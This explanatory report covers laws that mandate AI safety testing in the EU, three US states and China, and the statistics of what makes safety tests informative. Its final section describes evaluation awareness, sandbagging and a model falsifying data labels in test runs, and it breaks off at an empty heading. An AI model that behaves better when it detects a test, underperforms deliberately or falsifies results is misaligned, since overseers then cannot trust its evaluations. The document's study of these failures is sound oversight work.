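# Auditing the quality of mandated safety testing and documentation by AI developers

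## Which laws require AI developers to test their models and document the results?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, or frontier models, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. Until recently, the companies chose whether to test and how much to publish about the results. The European Union has required tests of the largest models since August 2025, and California has required the biggest developers to publish documents about severe risks since January 2026. A similar requirement takes effect in New York in January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028.

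Lawmakers in California and New York objected that developers' safety reporting was uneven. In the opening findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but add that not all developers were reporting in a way "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's lawmakers made the same point in nearly the same words. A mandate can reduce this unevenness by getting careless developers to test well. But it may instead lead all developers to produce the same document, correct under every heading and of little use to anyone who wants to know whether the model is dangerous. How much room there is for such box-ticking depends first on what the statutes require.

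### One imaginary release

People use "safety testing" to mean at least five different things, which are easiest to tell apart in a single example. Suppose a company called Corvid is about to release a model, Corvid 4.

In March, Corvid's staff ask the model 300 questions of the kind that someone growing a dangerous virus would need answered, and compare its score with working virologists' scores. This is an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Corvid may run the test itself or pay an outside evaluator, who need not examine anything at the company besides the model.

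Corvid had decided a year earlier how it would respond to such a score. In its *safety framework*, the published rules by which it assesses and reduces severe risks, the company wrote that it would not sell a model that matches the virologists until filters catch nearly all such questions.

On release day in May, Corvid publishes a *safety report*. It describes the virology test and others, gives the virology score, and explains what the company did in response. Developers usually call this document a system card or model card. The state laws call it a transparency report and allow either card in its place.

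An audit firm arrives the following January. An *audit* is a third party's check of a developer's claims, practices or legal compliance against a stated standard, so the firm checks whether the test took place before the release, whether the score in the report matches the score in the logs, and whether the right executive approved the filters. It does not need to put the 300 questions to the model again.

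A *certification* would go further. A recognised body would attest that Corvid 4, or Corvid itself, meets some standard, and the company could show the certificate to customers. None of the four laws requires one for a frontier model. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign to certify the results of the audit, but this does not certify the model.

Good work at one stage doesn't guarantee good work at the next. Corvid might run an excellent virology test but give it only one line in the report. Or an auditor might confirm that the company kept every promise in its framework, even though the framework contained very few.

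### Whom the laws cover, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 applies to all of these providers and requires only paperwork. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, with free open-source models exempt from the first two. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

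The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier once its training has taken 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. The Commission can also designate models at its own discretion, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's guidelines on who falls under the rules are not binding. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

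Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but EUbusiness notes that providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body in charge, spent the first year helping providers comply and began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Its powers include access to the models themselves (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed several of the Act's other requirements until December 2027, did not change these dates.

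Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply. It also sets standards for the tests. Signatories file a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report with the AI Office, under the European Commission's filing rules. For Corvid, these would be its safety framework and its safety report, written for a regulator. A provider that has not signed the Code must instead report how it intends to comply.

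The three American laws share most of their wording. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the later two copy its definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU figure, so a model can be subject to all of the European duties and none of the American ones. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold still has to publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, but it doesn't have to cover risk.

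These laws also cover only "catastrophic risks", so a developer could leave every other kind of harm out of its framework and still comply. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

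New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some descriptions still reflect the earlier bill, which also required that training cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, attribute that cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties to New York. Neither appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, which uses California's figures.

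LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and that the House passed the Senate's text unchanged by 110 to 0. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties take effect on 1 January 2028.

The starting date of the Illinois transparency report is less clear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its enacted form, delays only the framework and the audit until 2028, so by its wording the report requirement takes effect in 2027 with the rest of the Act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the signing, gives 2028 for the report as well. The difference may matter little, since California normally already requires much the same report from developers large enough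 to be covered by the Illinois duties.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models; Article 55 presumed to apply from 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | As California | As California |
| Who owes the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
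| Direct order to test | Yes, Article 55 | No | No | No |
| Main documents | Technical documentation; under the Code, a framework and model reports | Public framework and transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risks to the state | As California | As California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for incident reports | Duty to report serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
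| Outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly |
| Start | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### Testing, documents and promises

Article 55 is the only one of these provisions that explicitly orders a developer to evaluate its model. The state laws address testing less directly. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the core of SB 53, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. One topic is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses both the thresholds and the tests. Other topics include the safeguards that follow from those assessments, the review before release, the use of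 third parties, and the risks of using the model inside the company.

Once a developer has a framework, the law requires it to follow that framework. Suppose Corvid's framework said that two outside laboratories would each spend two weeks trying to get dangerous virology out of every new model. If Corvid releases Corvid 4 after hearing from only one of them, it has broken its framework and therefore the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. Suppose instead the framework said only that Corvid "assesses biological capabilities with suitable benchmarks before major releases". Corvid puts the 300 questions to the model once, without a search tool and without much effort to draw out a good answer, and the model scores poorly. Corvid has still followed its framework and, on a plain reading of the statute, complied with the law. In Europe, the AI Office could at least ask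 whether such a test was fit to identify the risk.

A developer can also weaken the standards it sets for itself, because all three states let it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The documentation duties are more definite, but they too specify topics and not depth. A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part. California and Illinois encourage, but expressly do not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The developer may also make cuts needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those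 concerns allow.

The transparency report is tied to a model's release. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, so a model that Corvid uses only internally needs no transparency report, however capable it is. For such models, the developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

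New York's text is slightly stricter than California's. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. A demanding regulator could use both the stricter wording and these powers to require more of developers.

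All three states also have a rule that bears more directly on quality. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. If Corvid announced that its single careless run had ruled out biological misuse, it could violate this rule, whatever its framework contained. However, the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that accurately reports a low score without comment has not misstated anything.

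### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act gives the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs and forbids financial interests between the auditor and the developer.

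Levi and colleagues describe this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the enacted text has the auditor examine compliance only with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the mandatory audit does not cover it. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if it had failed to tell the state about a serious accident, unless the failure also breached the developer's framework, which has to describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents.

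The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor saw. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

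The Act sets no standard for an adequate test of a model. It does not specify how many attempts a model should get at a task, which tools it should have, or how confident a developer must be before concluding that a risk is low. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that phrase governs how the auditor works. An auditor could confirm that Corvid had followed its own vague framework, but would have little ground under the Act to object that a single run of 300 questions was a poor test.

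The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so a developer that claims to follow a detailed testing standard gives its auditor a specific claim to check. Section 10 also covers the ban on misleading statements, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether Corvid's evidence supports its published conclusions. Nobody can know whether auditors will interpret their task this broadly until the first reports appear, in 2028 at the earliest.

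### Washington and the rest of the world

Congress has passed no comparable law. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports Governor Pritzker's complaint at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a de facto national framework coming from the states instead. California and New York can accept a federal rule in place of their own on incident reports, while Illinois can accept one in place of its whole Act, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

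Binding duties to test are even rarer elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It sorts individual provisions from primary legal and policy texts into four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. If a jurisdiction was confirmed to have no provisions in an area, the paper records that as a finding.

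Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost all of those bodies lack the power to act on what they find.

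The study is a working paper and does not cover the rules in the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. It does show how important the European duty is. Schwab and colleagues describe both sides of a dispute over whether that duty reaches users outside Europe. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but supply full documentation only to European customers, because a second, less detailed set of documents costs little to produce. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories to the EU's Code will in effect follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate model for each market would cost too much. The two arguments are compatible if testing is considered separately from documentation. A developer that has tested and modified its model for the EU has done so for all its customers, but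 it can still choose how much to tell those outside Europe.

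## What makes a safety test informative?

A safety test is informative to the extent that a dangerous model and a safe one would get different results on it. Suppose Corvid reports that it ran 50,000 tests on Corvid 4 before releasing it. The number shows that Corvid spent some effort on testing, but a reader worried about Corvid 4 needs to know whether a dangerous model would have passed the same tests, and the number doesn't show that.

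How much a passed test should reassure an observer depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Corvid 4 could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Corvid runs a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous model passes nine times in ten, and Corvid 4 passes. By Bayes' rule, the observer's estimate should fall to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1), or about 18 percent. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in twenty, the same result would lower the estimate to about 1 percent.

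Corvid cannot make up for a weak test by repeating it. If the test misses the danger because the model had no search tool, asking a thousand more questions without one won't reveal it either.

### Validity, reproducibility, coverage and elicitation

Researchers judge AI tests largely in terms borrowed from the experimental sciences. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institute RAND, defines internal validity, external validity and reproducibility for AI. The EU's Code of Practice now requires all three.

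A test has *internal validity* if its result reflects what the model did in the test and not a flaw in the method. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a study of ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of one set of airline-booking tasks, so a score of 38 percent on that set was not evidence of skill. Leaked questions also weaken internal validity, because a model trained on them may recall the answers instead of working them out.

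*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. Meta tested whether it would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for the fact that users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. The result may have been accurate for the model Meta tested, but it was a poor guide to how modified versions would behave.

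*Reproducibility* means that someone who uses the same data, code and settings gets a consistent result. Suppose Corvid's model scores 41 percent on its virology questions when Corvid tests it, and 55 percent when an outside laboratory tests it later. If Corvid did not record the instructions it gave the model or how long it let the model work, nobody can tell which figure to believe.

*Coverage* is the extent to which a set of tests spans the risks that matter. All 300 of Corvid's questions are about viruses, so they give almost no information about nerve agents, however carefully Corvid wrote them.

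*Elicitation* means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A test that allows one attempt at each task can badly understate what a persistent user would get. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of independent attempts has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the methods that developers report. It lists five-attempt scores in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests.

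Making a test more realistic can make it harder to reproduce. A fixed quiz is easy to rerun but looks little like real misuse. Two weeks of probing by an expert virologist is much closer to real misuse, but another virologist would not probe in quite the same way. Paskov and colleagues accept that some tests cannot be reproducible, but want developers to justify each case.

They also suggest fairly ordinary precautions, such as fixing sample sizes and statistical tests, randomising the order of questions, bringing in experts on the risk, and showing that the test questions were not used to develop the model. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles a longer list from fields including statistics, psychology and biology. It covers each stage of a test from design to documentation, with separate advice for benchmarks and for human uplift studies, which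 compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

Small flaws at several stages of a test can combine into a large one. Caban models an agent test as three stages: writing the tasks, simulating the user, and judging the result. If the stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, the whole test preserves at most 42 percent (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and nobody has measured the third stage for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. The individual flaws are better documented. Swapping one simulated user for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Of 55 papers on agent testing that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no statistic for how much their judges agreed beyond chance.

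### What a clean record proves

Say that Corvid sends 1,000 requests for dangerous virology through its filters, and the filters block every one. How often might they still fail in use?

Let the true failure rate be p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

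The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.003, or three failures per 1,000 uses. A filter with that failure rate would still complete 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

With 300 failure-free trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent, and with 20 it is 14 percent. Corvid would need about three million failure-free trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. The true rate may be far below the bound, even zero. But if Corvid 4 receives 100,000 such requests a year, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300 failures a year.

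People who mean harm can also keep trying. If filters fail three times in 1,000, someone who makes independent attempts has a 50% chance of getting through within about 230 tries. The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous abilities. A model that fails at a cyberattack in all 20 attempts might still have a one-in-seven chance of succeeding on each new attempt.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and test questions often aren't. Perhaps Corvid's staff wrote only 50 requests and had a program paraphrase each into 20 versions. If the filters treat every version of a request alike, Corvid has in effect run only 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.3 percent to 5.8 percent.

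Most real cases fall in between. Survey statisticians handle them with a rough correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group of similar ones and ρ runs from 0, if results within a group are unrelated, to 1, if they are identical. With ρ at 0.5, Corvid's 1,000 trials count as about 95 independent ones, and the bound is about 3 percent. Corvid can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because without any failures nobody can see whether failures come in clusters. It would have to argue for a value on other grounds.

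A mismatch between the test and real use is worse, because more trials do not reduce it. Suppose that 5 percent of real requests come at the end of a long conversation that approaches the dangerous question by degrees, and that Corvid tested only single messages. The test puts no limit at all on the failure rate in those conversations, so the bound for all requests is 0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.3 percent. If Corvid ran a thousand times as many single messages, the first term would almost vanish, but the second would stay at 5 percent. Corvid would learn more from a few hundred long conversations. (Even those could mislead if the model recognised them as tests and behaved better than usual.)

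### What public benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are cheap to run and common in developers' reports. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how fully popular benchmarks cover the sources of systemic risk listed in the EU's Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They then selected five and added a newer, harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

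The collection was too large to label by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, marking which of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the Code each one tested. The researchers tried three AI models on the same sample and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels agreed best with the experts', to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

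More than 100,000 questions were about a model's tendency to state falsehoods, and more than 55,000 were about discriminatory bias. Only 31 were about offensive hacking, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 about the ability to act autonomously. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

Even the large question counts overstate how much was tested. Most of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, where any wrong answer counted as a falsehood. Of the more than 9,500 questions that seemed to test whether a model can handle images and sound, the great majority only describe images or sound in text.

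The zeros come from six general benchmarks, so developers may still test for these abilities in other ways. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as the specialised tests that developers build for dangerous abilities. The labelling model also missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts assigned, so it may have missed a few relevant questions. The study still supports the conclusion that a developer could run all 194,955 questions, publish every score, and learn nothing about whether its model can escape supervision.

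The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says that safety benchmarks are still being developed for the Code's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### How the form of a question changes the score

A benchmark can cover the right risk and still give a score that depends heavily on how the tester administers it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by splitting up tasks or feeding its output back to it. Gringras registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

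In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions twice, once as multiple choice and once without the options, for a total of 4,400 answers. Without the options, models scored 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, which Gringras included as a test of knowledge, not safety. No simple correction could therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

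These shifts of about 5 to 20 points reflect the whole testing procedure, including the marking, and do not mean that the models became safer. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the free-response ones. This makes published scores harder to rely on, because a developer could raise its bias score by changing the format without changing the model. Two honest developers could also publish scores that look comparable but aren't.

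The marking method alone can change a test's conclusions. Gringras re-marked some of the answers with a crude rule that looks for words typical of a refusal, and found that using it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

Two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so it also changed the question format. Its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Corvid could not infer from either result how the scaffold would affect Corvid 4.

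There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Gringras designed the format experiment after seeing the main results, though before collecting its data. One of the models tested, Opus 4.6, also built most of the test software. And none of the benchmarks concerns catastrophic harm, so the size of the effect in a virology test is unknown. Still, bias and sycophancy are among the easier things to measure, and it would be surprising if tests of harder things were less sensitive to their design.

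### Europe's standards for testing

The EU's detailed testing rules are in Appendix 3 to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). They apply to the full risk assessment that signatories must complete before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, signatories can run lighter tests that need not meet Appendix 3.

The first rule requires tests to show "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It sets no minimum sample size or confidence level.

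The rule on elicitation goes further. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of underestimating what a model can do, including the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They must test with at least the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. Corvid's single run of 300 questions without a search tool would fail this rule if Corvid planned to sell the model with one.

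Safeguards also need testing, and the more a provider relies on them, the more thorough that testing needs to be. If Corvid relies on its filters to justify releasing a model, it must try to break them, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) or by training the model further.

Appendix 3 also requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. As evidence, the Code suggests a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a published and recognised test of the tester's own design, or three years' work in the field. Teams must also get enough access to the model, information, computing power and engineering help. The engineers should look for software bugs and refusals that could make the model seem less capable than it is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most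 risks and methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model under the same rules, unless an exemption applies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code also requires providers to leave a safety margin when they judge a risk acceptable, partly in case their tests failed to draw out the model's full ability. Providers must keep detailed descriptions of their tests for ten years and be able to justify their choice of methods to the AI Office. If later developments undermine a test's external validity enough to make the risk assessment materially inaccurate, they must update their report.

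Most of the rules depend on judgement, which makes them adaptable but open to dispute. The Code ties elicitation to the state of the art, so a method that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027, even if nobody amends the text. But a provider and a regulator can disagree in good faith about what the state of the art is. The more definite items, such as doctorates and working days, only describe what goes into a test. Corvid could give three virologists 20 business days and still get an uninformative result if it told them to study the wrong question.

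One of the exemptions also relies on the kind of score that Gringras found changeable. A provider can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one it has assessed. It must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, with a margin for measurement error. This comparison is not very informative unless both models are given the same questions in the same format and marked in the same way.

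### China's question banks

China took a more numerical approach. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, which submit an assessment report when they file their services with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025.

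Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern forbidden political and other illegal content, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services. Companies build question banks on these risks, draw a random sample from each, and check whether the model's answers meet a pass mark.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
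|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The numbers are the same in both versions, but their status differs. The 2024 document recommends the bank sizes and requires the samples and pass marks. The national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps only the 90 percent mark among its main requirements and moves the rest to an appendix "for reference".

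With fixed numbers, a company knows what it has to do, and an official can count the questions and check the arithmetic without knowing much about AI. The third bank is especially useful because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate the pass rate across the bank to within about two percentage points.

The estimate is only as reliable as the question bank, though, and the company can write the bank itself. It can meet every minimum and still choose easy questions and a format that raises the score. If a change of format can move a score by 5 to 20 points, a model could score above or below a 90 percent mark for reasons unrelated to its safety.

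The single pass mark also lets strong results on some risks hide very poor results on others. The standard requires at least 20 questions on each of the 14 risks outside politics and discrimination, and 20 questions are 1 percent of a 2,000-question bank. A model could therefore give an unsafe answer to every question on eight of those risks, including invasion of privacy and danger to a person's physical or mental health, and still score about 92 percent if it did well on everything else.

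The 2025 standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but if the training and test questions come from the same bank, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions. The advice to refresh the test banks monthly helps somewhat, provided that the new questions differ in substance from the old ones.

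The question banks also don't have to address the dangers that most concern European and American lawmakers. The 2024 document tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. None of these dangers is named among the 31 tested risks, partly because China wrote the standard mainly for services that can influence public opinion. Passing the test is still no evidence that a model cannot help build a weapon.

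The two approaches also require very different expertise from whoever checks the work. An inspector with a spreadsheet could confirm in an afternoon that a company had 2,000 questions, sampled 1,000 and scored 90 percent. But to decide whether Corvid's virology test used state-of-the-art elicitation, the AI Office needs someone with enough expertise to have designed a better test.

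## What if the model recognises the test?

Corvid could follow every rule in the EU's Appendix 3 and still reach the wrong conclusion about Corvid 4. If the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, even an accurate score is a poor guide to how it will behave for customers. This is a failure of external validity, and Corvid can't fix it by running the same test more carefully. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, but its engineers had written software to detect the tests. A model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it.

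### Recognition, good behaviour and holding back

Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. It is often harmless. Corvid's 300 virology questions, for example, look like a quiz. If Corvid 4 notes this in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and then answers as it would answer anyone, the remark doesn't make the score less reliable.

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. Suppose Corvid tests whether Corvid 4, working as a coding agent, will delete a colleague's files to finish a job faster. The model suspects a test and leaves the files alone, although it would have deleted them in ordinary use.

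A model looks safer if it does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If Corvid 4 could match the virologists but deliberately gives wrong answers, which is called *sandbagging*, Corvid will conclude that its framework doesn't call for filters. Under the EU's Code, providers should guard against sandbagging, but a low score doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the task or deliberately underperformed.

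An experiment on an older model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives direct evidence that recognition can improve behaviour. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, about 13 percent of the time the model challenged its testers or refused to answer. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns that grew active when a scenario looked fake. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement.

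Anthropic suspects that noticing a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. That would be less worrying than scheming, but it would inflate the test result just as much.

### What OpenAI found in its own models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra. The new model's system card records more signs of evaluation awareness than OpenAI had seen in the earlier model. The blogger thezvi quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the same finding.

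OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage. Apollo tested a near-final version of the model in six artificial environments over three days. In 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting, the model wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6 percent of samples.

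Apollo also saw very little misbehaviour. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b when it takes a situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the observed rate is (1 − a) × b. If it recognises half of them, the true rate is only twice the observed one. For recognition alone to explain the drop from Sol's 36 percent to Astra's 0.17 percent, Astra would have had to recognise about 99.5 percent of the runs as tests, roughly twice the share in which it mentioned a test. That is possible, because a model can recognise a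 test without mentioning it, but it is a lot to assume. Apollo is right to be cautious about how safe the model is in absolute terms, but it is less clear that recognition explains the whole improvement.

Test recognition weakens the evidence from a record with no failures more than from a record with some. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 trials but recognised 950 of them as tests, and would have behaved well in those 950 however it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Only the other 50 trials are then informative, and the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to 5.8 percent.

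There is less evidence that these models sandbag. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra, with a few scores slightly lower, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi guesses that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back, but a difference between the two sets of tests could also explain the results. OpenAI did find that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to, but that doesn't show that it tends to do so without being told.

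### The July incident, replayed

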